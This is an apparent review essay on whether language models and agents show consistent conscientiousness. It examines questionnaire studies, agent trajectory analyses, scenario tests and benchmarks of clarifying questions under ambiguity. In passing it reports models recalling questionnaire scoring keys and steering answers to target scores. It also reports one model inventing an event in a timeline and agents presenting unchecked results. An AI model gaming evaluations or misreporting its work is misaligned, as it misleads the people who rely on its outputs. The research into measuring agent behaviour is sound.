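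Models' answers overlap across other questionnaires too. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, emotion, values and well-being. One component explained 47.1% of the variance in questionnaire scores, and the next explained 12.0%. The first component reflects, at most in part, being a good assistant. Models at one end leaned toward socially desirable statements, while models at the other were readier to claim an inner life, including bodily sensations and emotional distress. Human ratings of what the statements meant explained only 22.1% of the variation in how closely each statement tracked the component. Because Plisiecki and colleagues reduced each questionnaire to a single score, their analysis can't show whether conscientiousness separates from the other traits within a questionnaire.

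A tendency to agree with everything can also produce a high alpha, but only if agreeing with most of the statements moves the score in the same direction. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks. When few or no items were reverse-keyed, models' answers to different items correlated .61 on average, which would give a nine-item scale an alpha of .93. When about half were reverse-keyed, the average correlation was near zero. The share of reverse-keyed items correlated more strongly with models' consistency (*r* = −.95) than with people's (*r* = −.41). A high alpha for a model is therefore weak evidence that a scale measures one trait, unless the scale is balanced.

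### The favorable case: one model playing many people

The best evidence that questionnaires can work on models comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The researchers tested 18 models on the BFI-44 and the IPIP-NEO, a 300-statement Big Five inventory. To get varied respondents, they simulated 1,250 per model by combining 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the response options. The biographies contained everyday remarks such as "I like to remodel homes" rather than descriptions of personality. The researchers presented each statement separately and recorded the model's most probable response option.

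Models trained to follow instructions gave reliable scores. For the tuned version of Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM, reliability averaged in the mid to high .90s across the five traits, while the untuned version's alphas, a measure of reliability, ranged from −.55 to .67.

The two inventories also agreed with each other, which psychologists call convergent validity. The correlation between a trait's scores on the two inventories, averaged over the five traits, was .90 for both GPT-4o and the largest tuned PaLM, compared with .05 for the untuned 62-billion-parameter model. The largest tuned PaLM's conscientiousness scores also correlated with measures of how much the simulated respondent valued achievement (.74), conformity (.73) and security (.59), which conscientious people tend to value too.

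The traits were also reasonably distinct. In GPT-4o, scores for the same trait on the two inventories correlated more strongly than scores for different traits, by .48 on average. That implies that different traits correlated at around .4, which is well below the .90 in the "good assistant" example but too high for the traits to be independent. The traits were less distinct in GPT-3.5 Turbo, where different traits correlated at roughly .56.

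Serapio-García and colleagues then tested whether the scores were related to anything besides other questionnaires. They added personality descriptions at nine levels to the biographies, using adjectives such as "lazy" and "hardworking" for conscientiousness. The largest model in each of four families wrote social media updates in character, and a program that estimates personality from text rated the updates. Questionnaire scores and text ratings correlated .67 on average, compared with .38 in earlier research on people. For conscientiousness, the level in the prompt correlated .68 to .81 with the program's rating.

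The human figure is a poor benchmark here because the same personality description shaped both the model's questionnaire answers and its updates, while people in the earlier research were given no such description. The prompted levels typically correlated at least .80 with the questionnaire scores, and their correlations with the text ratings averaged .68 to .82. If the prompt were the only link between scores and updates, the expected correlation would be the product of these figures, about .54 to .66 or somewhat more. That leaves little of the observed .67 for anything else to explain.

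These results show that a capable model can work out which self-descriptions belong together and keep a character consistent across two questionnaires and a writing task. This is useful when a model has to play a role, such as a careless clerk in a training exercise. But the correlations describe how scores change from one character to another, so they could be the same whether the model's default conscientiousness score was 2 or 5.

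Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025), in *MindShift*, report similar results for scales from the MMPI-2, a questionnaire that clinicians use to assess personality and mental disorders. Their models also answered in character, and alphas were mostly around .8. Strongly worded descriptions of a trait moved large tuned models' scores in the expected direction 98–100% of the time. The researchers treat these shifts as evidence that the scales measure the intended traits. But instruction-following alone would produce the same shifts, since the description more or less tells the model how to answer.

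### The unfavorable case: the human structure doesn't appear

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, also had models answer in character, using biographies taken from the work of Serapio-García and colleagues. But they examined how the individual statements grouped together. They gave the BFI-2 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and collected 100 completed questionnaires per model in each set-up. None of the models reproduced the five clean groups of statements found in people. The confirmatory results, averaged over the five traits, were:

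| Respondents | Alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three facets per trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | .87 | .79 | .90 |
| GPT-4 | .90–.92 | .74–.78 | .50–.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | .70–.72 | .51–.74 | .39 |
| Llama 2 | .85–.94 | .47–.49 | .46–.61 |

The ranges cover prompts with and without the model's earlier answers. GPT-4's alphas are at least as high as people's. A factor model with one factor per trait fits GPT-4's answers about as well as people's, though it fits neither well. Splitting the traits into facets improved the fit for people but made it much worse for GPT-4.

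One hundred questionnaires is a small sample for 60 statements, and small samples tend to lower the CFI, so the exact values don't deserve much weight. The results also don't directly contradict the favorable ones, because Serapio-García and colleagues correlated scores averaged over many statements, and such averages can agree even when the individual statements don't group neatly by trait. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the results may also differ because the 300-statement inventory's length makes it more reliable, or because PaLM is better at simulating a range of people.

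In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave the HEXACO-60 questionnaire to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo without assigning them characters to play. They ran each model about 400 times at varying temperatures and compared the answers with those of 365 people. The questionnaire measures six traits, including conscientiousness, with ten statements each. In the human data, the statements mostly grouped by trait, as expected. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 data, the groups were mostly arbitrary, and the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed statements. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some statements in every run, which made factor analysis impossible. Judged by average scores alone, the models would have looked at least as conscientious as people.

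But 400 runs of one model may not be like 400 people. If a model is more like one person, the differences between runs could be mostly sampling noise, and we wouldn't expect to find the Big Five by having one person fill in the same form 400 times. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but reply that the relationships between traits should still make sense, and in GPT-3.5 Turbo they didn't. Its honesty-humility scores correlated about +.4 with each of four dark traits, including sadistic cruelty, while in people these correlations ranged from −.33 to −.57.

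Both studies used models that are now old. I give the most weight to the 244-model study by Zierahn and colleagues because it is more recent and compares models with each other, rather than treating repeated runs or invented characters as a population.

### Models know the questionnaires

A model's training data may also include the questionnaire. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used inventories and found that they could recall the statements accurately, identify how answers are scored, and adjust their answers to reach a target score. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, warns that answers to a familiar inventory may reflect memorized associations rather than a trait.

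Models' familiarity with the scoring key weakens the favorable evidence more than the unfavorable evidence. A model that has learned that "does a thorough job" and "perseveres until the task is finished" belong to the same scale can answer them alike whenever it simulates a diligent character. That would produce high reliability and good agreement between inventories. It is harder to see why familiarity with the key would make the structure found in human answers disappear from a model's answers.

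Peereboom and colleagues' second questionnaire, which measures dark traits, came out in December 2021, after the training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 ended. Each model's answers to its items had too little in common to justify factor analysis, while their answers to the older HEXACO-60 had enough. Some of the structure in models' answers might therefore come from familiarity with the questionnaire. But the questionnaires also differ in subject, and a chat model's answer to "I enjoy seeing people hurt" probably varies little.

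### A mismatched method or a missing trait?

Failing to find the human factors doesn't show that models lack stable dispositions. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether the problem lies in the instrument or the model, and point out that many statements assume the respondent has a body or a will, such as "I like to go to parties."

Better wording doesn't seem to be enough to separate the traits. Zierahn and colleagues found that the original statements, written for humans, were not suitable for describing models, but that adapted versions could be. When they gave the models the best-rated inventory, the traits still merged.

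A stronger defense is that factor analysis describes differences among respondents, so it can miss traits that are separate within each one. Suppose a shop sells cheap laptops with slow processors and dim screens, and expensive ones with fast processors and bright screens. Speed and brightness would merge into one factor, although the processor and the screen are separate parts. Developers similarly train assistants to be diligent, polite and calm, and some models become more so on all three than others. Zierahn and colleagues found that this kind of training shifts scores toward desirable traits, and Lin notes that it can leave answers so uniformly favorable that only one general factor remains. Diligence could then be a separate habit in each model even though the questionnaires can't isolate it. But a conscientiousness score that mostly repeats the agreeableness score is of little use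 for choosing between agents.

Lin proposes redefining psychological concepts for models by keeping the role a concept plays in theory and dropping the parts that assume a human mind. For conscientiousness, that might mean dropping statements about tidy rooms and keeping ones about checking work before reporting it as finished. Some researchers have built questionnaires from models' own behaviors, and others have replaced self-ratings with scenarios. TRAIT, the test set introduced in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024), places personality questions in varied real-life situations. Liu and colleagues wrote scenarios that produced a highly repeatable profile for each model.

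That is good evidence that models differ consistently in the courses of action they choose. But scenarios can have artifacts too. Meyer and colleagues' battery included choices between gambles, and some models favored an option because of its label or position. On tasks where the risky option appeared about equally often under each label, models' choices showed almost no consistency. A scenario test therefore needs to vary whether the careful option comes first or second.

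A repeatable profile could also reflect twenty unrelated preferences, or one general tendency to pick the respectable answer. For conscientiousness to count as a distinct trait, models' choices about order, persistence and duty would have to correlate more strongly with each other than with their choices about, say, kindness.

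## Do agents differ consistently in how they plan and check their work?

Agents differ consistently in how much planning and analysis they write down as they work. There is weaker evidence that they differ consistently in how much they check their work, and it is unclear whether planning and checking belong to one trait.

### Turning agent runs into numbers

Zhao and colleagues gathered 345,667 trajectories from runs that other teams had published for 21 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. They sorted these into 12 kinds of task, including software engineering, web browsing, customer dialogue and security. They then dropped 63,485 runs by models outside their target list, mostly experimental variants, along with records that contained only a result and runs with fewer than five steps. They also dropped 49 models that appeared in only one kind of task, because those runs couldn't show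 whether a habit carries over to other kinds.

That left 179,747 runs. The researchers sampled at most 30 from each combination of model, task and harness, balancing successes and failures where they knew the outcome. This produced the sample of 27,803 runs from 80 models.

OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B then read all 947,383 steps. It picked out up to three short quotes per step, each showing a distinct act, and sorted them into ten groups such as planning, reasoning, executing and evaluating. The researchers turned these labels into 211 features of each run, which describe how often each kind of act occurs, which acts share a step, which act tends to follow which, and whether an act comes early or late. For example, one feature is the share of all acts that are planning, and another is the probability that planning follows an evaluation. The word-counting program LIWC-22 supplied 107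 more features from the agents' prose, such as the percentage of polite words, for a total of 318.

To remove the effects of task and harness, the researchers modeled each feature as

value = overall average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + noise,

and subtracted the estimated task and harness effects. The model effect has to be in the equation. Without it, a harness that mostly ran one planful model would get the credit for that model's planning. For the same reason, the researchers excluded harnesses that had run only one model. The correction has a limit, because it subtracts the same amount from every model. If a harness makes one model plan much more and another only a little more, some of its influence remains in the scores.

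### Which habits are consistent

Three filters removed the features that didn't behave like traits.

| Filter | Requirement | Threshold | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Two random halves of a model's runs on a task give similar averages | Reliability of .70 | 179 |
| Consistency | Models keep roughly the same order from one kind of task to another | Average correlation of .30 | 118 |
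| Discriminability | Enough of the variance between runs lies between models | Share of .10 | 79 |

Planning passed easily. The share of an agent's actions that went to planning had a stability of .96, and models' averages on this measure correlated .52 from one kind of task to another. For reasoning, which here means analyzing what the agent has just seen, the figures were .96 and .49.

Zhao and colleagues took their .30 threshold for consistency from Mischel's figure for people. By that standard, agents' planning looks more consistent than human behavior, but the comparison favors the agents because their figures average many runs, while many of the human correlations come from single occasions. The result still shows that models that plan a lot in one kind of work tend to plan a lot in others.

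Checking is harder to assess. The closest measure of it, the share of an agent's acts labeled as evaluation, is not among the 79 features that survived. The surviving features that involve evaluation describe what the agent does next, such as how often it returns to planning. Models may not differ much in how often they check, or the labels may be too poor to show a difference.

GPT-OSS-120B's labels look poor. A human annotator labeled 56 steps from eight trajectories, and Cohen's kappa between the two sets of labels (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) was .30 overall, .22 for planning, .14 for reasoning and −.16 for evaluation, slightly worse than chance. The sample is small, and the annotator found evaluation in only seven steps. Even so, these data are not good evidence that agents lack consistent checking habits.

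The weak agreement also makes the planning result harder to interpret. GPT-OSS-120B labeled 22 of the 56 steps as containing planning, while the human labeled 11. If GPT-OSS-120B counts any phrase like "next, I'll" as planning, a model that often uses such phrases will get a consistently high score that partly reflects its phrasing.

### What "planful" and "deliberate" measure

The researchers ran separate factor analyses on the 31 surviving features of agents' acts and the 48 surviving features of their wording. Two factors, "planful" and "deliberate", explained 78% of the variance in the act features. Four factors, "talkative", "responsible", "energetic" and "absolutist", explained 71% of the variance in the wording features. The researchers chose the names after seeing which features loaded on each factor.

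The planful and deliberate factors are the closest to conscientiousness. A planful model says what it will do next at almost every step, and returns to planning after it evaluates, reflects or decides. Its steps also combine more kinds of acts. A deliberate model spends much of each step analyzing what it just observed, while a model low on this factor goes from one tool call to the next with little analysis.

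Scores are in standard deviations from the average model:

| Model | Planful | Deliberate | "Responsible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.98 | −1.07 | −1.30 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.72 | −0.29 | −0.57 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 1.02 | 2.57 | −1.28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.97 | −0.45 | 4.33 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.46 | 3.22 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | −2.65 | −1.16 | 0.95 |

A high planful score doesn't mean a model plans well or follows its plans. In one example, GPT-5.1 makes a plan at the start and then runs long batches of commands. A person who worked like that and kept to the plan might well seem more conscientious than one who announced a new intention every few minutes.

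The score also depends on how much of a model's thinking appears in the trajectory. Almost every OpenAI model scores below zero on planful. OpenAI doesn't release the raw reasoning of its proprietary models, so some of their planning may be missing from the trajectory. That probably doesn't fully explain the low scores, because OpenAI's two open models, whose reasoning users can read, also score low (−1.28 and −1.71).

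The "responsible" factor is misleadingly named, because it reflects cooperative wording. Models score high if they often write "we", "you", "please" and "thanks", and low if they write more in the first person singular and with more certainty. Zhao and colleagues match the factor to agreeableness. An agent that wrote "Thanks, we'll keep your files safe" would gain points for the wording even if it then deleted the files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 4.33 is therefore not evidence that it was unusually dependable.

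The planful and deliberate factors don't depend on any one kind of task. The researchers repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out a different kind of task each time. Both factors reappeared every time, with loadings almost the same as in the original analysis (a similarity of at least .97, where 1 is identical). The individual features were less robust, as only 18 of the 31 passed the filters every time.

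Claude Opus 4.5 seems to appear twice in the published scores, once with a release date in its name and once without. The two entries score −0.03 and −0.69 on planful, and −0.66 and 2.38 on absolutist, which counts negations and words like "always". If they are the same model, the scores are imprecise enough that a gap of half a standard deviation in planful between two models may not reflect a real difference.

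### How many runs it takes

A feature passes the discriminability filter if as little as 10% of its variance lies between models, with the other 90% between runs of the same model. A single run is therefore weak evidence about a model, but an average over many runs can be much more reliable.

Let *ρ* be the share of variance that lies between models. If a researcher averages *k* runs of each model, the reliability of the averages has the same form as Cronbach's alpha:

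*kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

This is the expected correlation between those averages and the averages from *k* new runs of each model. At the threshold of .10, it is 1.0/1.9 = .53 with 10 runs and 3.0/3.9 = .77 with 30. It is higher for planning and reasoning because more of their variance lies between models.

| Feature | 1 run | 10 runs | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the threshold (*ρ* = .10) | .10 | .53 | .77 |
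| Share of planning (*ρ* = .24) | .24 | .76 | .90 |
| Share of reasoning (*ρ* = .28) | .28 | .80 | .92 |

Suppose that two models' true averages on a feature at the threshold differ by one standard deviation of the variation between models. If the noise is normally distributed, comparing one run of each model ranks them correctly about 59% of the time, so a user who judges which agent is more careful from so little evidence does only slightly better than chance. Averaging ten runs of each model raises this to 77%, and averaging 30 raises it to 90%.

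The runs also need to cover different kinds of work. Thirty runs of the same coding task measure how a model handles that task. A model's standing on planning in one kind of work correlates only about .52 with its standing in another. Averaging over four kinds of work raises the reliability to about .81, assuming each is measured perfectly.

### Habits on everyday tasks

The benchmarks that Zhao and colleagues used mostly test coding and command-line work. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers more ordinary requests, such as help with a heating bill or a lesson plan. Its agents could search the web, run Python code and question a simulated user, who answered in character and could ask for up to two revisions.

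To decide what to measure, three of the researchers each spent more than 20 hours reading 408 trajectories, and three language models read the same ones. Together they proposed 716 ways agents differed, which the team merged into 23 behavioral axes. Each axis has a definition, a set of labels and a rule for choosing between them. The researchers then ran 18 models three times on each of 86 new tasks, producing 4,644 trajectories, and had another model label each trajectory on every axis.

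Four of the axes are close to conscientiousness. The percentages below are averages over 14 of the models and exclude cases where the axis didn't apply.

| Axis | What the labels distinguish | One result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning visibility | No visible plan, a plan at the start, a plan revised as needed, or a plan that governs the work throughout | 8.8% had a plan only at the start |
| Initial result check | A check with a tool, a check by visible working, a claim of checking, or nothing | 59.6% had no visible check |
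| Recheck after feedback | The same options, after the user corrects or challenges something | 36.6% had no visible recheck |
| Constraint preservation | Whether earlier requirements survive in later versions | 27.4% kept them inconsistently |

These figures measure checking more directly than anything in the benchmark study, and they allow for large differences between models. In more than half of cases, agents could have checked their first result but presented it without showing or claiming any check. Again, checks made in hidden reasoning wouldn't count.

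The labels seem better than those of Zhao and colleagues. When at least two of three human annotators agreed, the labeling model chose their label 83.5% of the time. But pairs of annotators agreed only 62.6% of the time, so some of the distinctions are hard to draw.

To test whether a model's habits carried over between tasks, Song and colleagues built a profile of each model from a random half of the tasks and looked for the most similar profile among those built from the other half. Over 1,000 random splits, the closest match was the same model 89.86% of the time and always came from the same model family. The match was the same model 80.21% of the time when profiles were built from nine tasks, and 42.18% when they were built from one. Guessing would be right less than 10% of the time.

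This is strong evidence that models have recognizable ways of working, but weaker evidence about planning and checking in particular. A profile uses all 23 axes at once, including how often a model searches the web and how many decorative symbols it puts in its answers. A model could be easy to recognize from those habits even if it checked its work erratically. All the models also used the same instructions and tools, so the result doesn't show that the profiles would hold in a different harness.

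A single run reveals little about any one of a model's habits, but it can be enough to identify the model when all the axes are combined. In a separate comparison on 17 other tasks, two runs of the same model got the same label on the average axis 63.9% of the time, compared with 52.5% for runs of different models. A simple classifier that combined all the axes could tell which of two known models had produced which of two runs 92.2% of the time, on a kind of task it hadn't seen in training.

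### Choosing, advising and doing

Trajectories don't separate organization, productiveness and responsibility, but Liu and colleagues' two-option scenarios do, with 160 scenarios for each facet. The productiveness scenarios contrast doing enough to meet the request with putting in extra effort to make the result more useful. The responsibility scenarios contrast leaving missing details for other people to catch with dealing with them upfront.

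The scenarios for each facet divide equally among four settings. The model says what it would do itself, advises someone on an everyday matter, recommends how to handle a task, or carries out the task. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, chose the organized option at these rates:

| Setting | Example | Organized choices |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing for itself | Sorting thirty jumbled spice jars, or rummaging | 75% |
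| Everyday advice | Shopping with a running list, or without one | 87.5% |
| Task advice | Moving 200 recipes into one tagged app, or leaving them scattered | 97.5% |
| Doing the task | Sorting the notes of a meeting about an outage, or keeping their order | 65% |

The model recommended order in 97.5% of scenarios but imposed order in its own work in 65%. Each rate comes from 40 scenarios, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. However, the two settings used different scenarios, which could explain some of it.

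Similar shifts appeared across all 20 patterns of behavior in the study and all nine models with profiles. A model's rate for a given pattern varied by an average of 23.4 percentage points between the highest and lowest of the four settings. A model's profile when giving everyday advice correlated .89 with its profile when giving task advice, but its profile when choosing for itself correlated only .63 with its profile when doing tasks. A test of advice alone could therefore be a poor guide to how an agent works.

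Within a setting, each model's profile was very stable, with an average correlation of .933 between halves of the scenarios. But each correlation was calculated across the 20 patterns within one model. If every model chose order and avoided skydiving to the same degree, their profiles would all be stable even though the models didn't differ. The average therefore doesn't show that the scenarios can rank models by organization.

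Liu and colleagues made both options sensible so that a model couldn't simply pick the respectable answer, as it can on a questionnaire. But this means the tests measure style more than care. For example, there is nothing wrong with keeping meeting notes in their original order. Because neither option is careless, the tests can't identify a careless model.

An agent can be orderly without being careful. Given the outage notes, Llama-3.1-8B chose the organized option and sorted the notes neatly under headings, but it also invented an event. The notes record one message to affected merchants, at 15:10. The model's timeline adds an earlier message at 14:10 and calls the one at 15:10 a second attempt. The test counts this as an organized response, though the timeline would mislead a colleague who relied on it.

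Another concern is that the more controlled option is always B, so a model that tended to choose B would look organized, productive and responsible at once. Meyer and colleagues found that some models favor an option because of its label or position. Such a bias can't explain the differences between the four settings, but it could inflate all the rates and make the three facets seem more closely related than they are.

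The researchers also gave the models the original questionnaires and put both sets of results on a scale from 0 to 100. Questionnaire scores and choice rates differed by 22.7 points on average. The gap was at least 25 points in 34.4% of comparisons and at least 40 points in 20.0%. The largest average gap, 47.5 points, was for acting rashly when upset, where models often described themselves as more impulsive than they were in their choices.

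The 22.7-point gap arises partly because the two scores use different units. A model that rates itself 4 out of 5 on every organization statement gets a questionnaire score of 75. If it chooses the organized option every time, its choice rate is 100 and the gap is 25 points, though both results describe a very organized model. The gap shows that a questionnaire score can't replace a choice rate, but not whether models that describe themselves as more organized also make more organized choices.

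### Is there one trait behind these habits?

A model's position on the planful factor barely predicts its position on the deliberate factor, because Zhao and colleagues used varimax rotation, which makes factors easier to interpret while forcing them to be uncorrelated. This method would produce two uncorrelated factors even if the underlying habits went together, so the result doesn't count against a single trait.

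The published loadings show that they do go together. The share of planning loads .78 on planful and .53 on deliberate, and the share of reasoning loads .30 and .95. With uncorrelated factors, the model implies that two features correlate by the sum of the products of their loadings:

(.78 × .30) + (.53 × .95) = .74.

Models that devote a larger share of their acts to planning also tend to devote a larger share to analysis. The correlation is strong, especially given that an act labeled as planning can't also be labeled as analysis, so a larger share of one leaves less room for the other.

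The .74 may reflect how much of its reasoning a model writes out rather than how carefully it works. A model that writes three sentences before each command gives the labeler more planning and reasoning to label than one that writes nothing. The number of acts that GPT-OSS-120B labeled per step loads positively on both factors (.62 and .45), while executing commands late in a run loads negatively on both (about −.60).

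Shared training is another possible explanation. The factor analysis treats every model as a separate case, but the 78 model entries with published scores come from only 11 developers, and 18 of the entries are OpenAI's. Differences between developers account for about half of the variance in planfulness. OpenAI's models average about −1.0, while those from Alibaba and Moonshot average 0.8 to 0.9. If a few developers happen to train for both planning and analysis, the two will correlate across the 78 entries even if nothing else connects them, and the sample will contain far fewer than 78 independent cases.

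Models from the same family also tend to behave alike on everyday tasks. Song and colleagues found an average similarity of .80 between models, where 1 means identical profiles, but .93 within GPT-5.6 and .91 within both Qwen and Gemma. The Claude models were an exception at .77, largely because Opus and Haiku behaved differently.

In their data, knowing a run's label on one axis reduced the uncertainty about its label on another by only 3.4% on average across all 253 pairs of axes, and the researchers conclude that most of the axes capture different aspects of behavior. This is evidence against a single trait affecting all 23 axes. It is weaker evidence against conscientiousness, because the average includes pairs that conscientiousness wouldn't be expected to link, such as those involving emoji use.

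A reduction of 3.4% is also larger than it sounds. For two yes-or-no habits that each occur half the time, it corresponds to a correlation of about .22. Twelve questionnaire statements that correlated at about .22 on average would form a scale with an alpha of about .77, which most psychologists would accept.

More importantly, the 3.4% describes single runs, while a trait concerns a model's average behavior. Suppose that models' true averages for planning and checking were perfectly correlated, but that only 10% of the variance in each habit came from differences between models and the rest was independent noise. The two habits would then correlate at just .10 across single runs, and knowing one would reduce the uncertainty about the other by less than 1%. If differences between models accounted for 25% of the variance, the reduction would be about 4.5%. A small figure for single runs is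 therefore consistent with either one strong trait or several unrelated habits.

Evidence from inside a model gives less support for a single trait. In Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues found that the internal directions for steering organization and productiveness were almost unrelated, with a cosine of .03 (identical directions would have a cosine of 1). This result comes from one small model, and the directions come from choices between two sensible options.

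A fairer test would average each model's results over many runs, then measure whether planning, checking, rechecking and keeping to requirements correlate more strongly with each other than with unrelated habits, such as how often the model searches the web. The same pattern would also have to appear among models from different developers. Trajectories like those that Song and colleagues collected contain most of what this test needs, though 18 models from a few families are too few for a conclusive answer.

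## How can caution under ambiguity be tested?

A good test of caution gives an agent pairs of nearly identical tasks, one complete and one with something missing, and scores whether the agent treats them differently. The best agents of early 2026 did moderately well on such tests. Agents in general were barely more careful when a mistake would be permanent.

If a user tells an agent to "delete the old backups", "old" could mean older than a month, or everything except the latest copy. The agent can ask, state an assumption and go ahead, guess silently, or stop. It has the same options when a fact is missing, such as which of three customers named Smith should get a refund. The agent's choice is the closest counterpart in agents to deliberation, or thinking before acting. One of AGENTHABIT's 23 axes records how agents handle missing information.

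### When a question is worth asking

An agent should ask when

chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking.

If a wrong guess takes 60 minutes to repair and a question takes 5 minutes of the user's time, the agent should guess only when its chance of error is below 5/60, or about 8%. At a 30% chance of error, guessing leads to 18 minutes of repair on average, so the agent should ask.

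If the agent is about to delete the only copy of files that took 40 hours to make, the break-even point falls to 5/2,400, or about 0.2%, so an agent that is 99% sure should still ask. If nobody could recreate the files, almost any real doubt would justify a question.

Stating an assumption can be cheaper than either asking or guessing silently. Suppose that a stated assumption takes half a minute to read, and that a user who reads it catches a wrong guess early enough to cut the repair from 60 minutes to 20. The average costs in minutes are:

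| Response | 30% chance of error | 10% chance of error | 1% chance of error, permanent deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess silently | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| State the assumption and proceed | 6.5 | 2.5 | 24.5 |
| Ask first | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When an agent has a 10% chance of being wrong, its best choice is to state its assumption and proceed. Stating the assumption is useless if the action is a permanent deletion, because the user reads it too late to prevent the loss.

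This version of the rule assumes that the answer resolves the ambiguity. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general rule from decision theory. The value of a question is the expected value of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected value of the best action now. The agent asks when this value outweighs the downside of asking. A question has no value if no answer would change what the agent does. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated these quantities before each decision in tasks such as guessing games and online shopping. The method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

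One of those alternatives was to ask until the model's confidence passed a fixed threshold, regardless of the stakes. But an agent that is 90% confident should ask if a mistake would take 60 minutes to repair, and guess if it would take 20.

In most tests, a person or a model judges whether a clarifying question was worthwhile. *Ask2Decide*, the benchmark in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), avoids relying on such judgments by posing each decision as an optimization problem. A solver then computes how much each missing fact could change the best decision. This method works for decisions with a measurable best answer, but not for a request to make a report "more professional".

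### Why the rate of asking is a poor score

If two agents both ask a question on 80% of ambiguous tasks, a test with only ambiguous tasks would give them the same score. But agent A might also ask on 20% of clear tasks and agent B on 70%, which would mean that B asks almost regardless of whether the task is ambiguous.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates two things that affect the rate. Assume that each task gives the agent some amount of evidence that something is missing, that this evidence is normally distributed with the same spread for clear and ambiguous tasks, and that the agent asks whenever it exceeds a certain level. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"), and it measures how well the agent tells the cases apart. The level at which the agent asks is its response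 criterion, *c*, which reflects its general readiness to ask. If *H* is the rate of asking on ambiguous tasks and *F* the rate on clear ones,

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations. For A, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. For B, it is 0.84 − 0.52 = 0.32.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Asks on ambiguous tasks | 80% | 80% |
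| Asks on clear tasks | 20% | 70% |
| d′ | 1.68 | 0.32 |
| Criterion (negative = readier to ask) | 0 | −0.68 |

Only d′ resembles good judgment. The statement "I see myself as someone who is cautious" fits B at least as well as A.

The criterion still matters to users because needless questions take up their time. If one task in ten is ambiguous, each agent asks 8 useful questions per 100 tasks, but A also asks 18 needless ones and B asks 63. At 5 minutes per question, the needless ones take 90 minutes for A and 315 for B. Even A asks more needless questions than useful ones, so it should ask less readily when a mistake would do little harm. It should ask more readily when a mistake would do serious harm. A second test of judgment is therefore whether an agent adjusts its criterion to the stakes.

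### Underspecified software tasks

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, started with 500 real software issues that human reviewers had found sufficiently detailed. GPT-4o wrote a vaguer summary of each. The agent received either the full issue or the summary and could question a simulated user, also GPT-4o, who had the full text. The researchers tried three prompts that encouraged questions to different degrees. These are the results for the strongest, with d′ calculated from the published error rates:

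| Model | Asked on summaries | Asked on full issues | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 3% | 2.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 90% | 36% | 1.64 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 34% | 6% | 1.14 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 6% | 4% | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 93% | 0.08 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | Undefined |

Llama 3.1 asked questions on the most summaries but could barely tell them from complete issues. Qwen 3 Coder, which solved software problems about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, never asked questions under any prompt. With the mildest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on only 56% of summaries.

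The test is probably too easy in one respect. GPT-4o tended to strip out code snippets and error messages, so a model could recognize many of the summaries by their appearance. Gaps in real tasks are harder to see, and many appear only after work begins.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki et al., 2026) tested agents on hidden gaps of this kind. Human annotators put 1,131 gaps into 300 database and software tasks, usually three to five per task. For instance, one database task was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it had access to the database, but only 11% when it didn't. A test in which the agent only reads the instruction would therefore miss most of its ability to find gaps.

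The researchers score questions with Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of recall (the share of gaps that the agent asked about) and precision (the share of its questions that concerned a real gap). An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking fifty questions has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. Every task contains gaps, so d′ cannot be calculated, but precision partly replaces it by penalizing needless questions.

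No model did well on both parts. On database tasks, GPT-5.4 found only 23% of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 59%, but just 36% of its questions were relevant. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the information, and 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. On software tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%.

Those drops make the agents look worse at asking than they are, because missing a single gap fails the task. If an agent had an independent 60% chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find all four in only 13% of tasks.

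The gaps in these tests are artificial. *SWE-Clar* (2026), by contrast, takes its 100 incomplete requests from software jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, each paying at least $4,000. A model drew up the missing requirements from the conversations between client and freelancer, so the gaps are ones that clients left.

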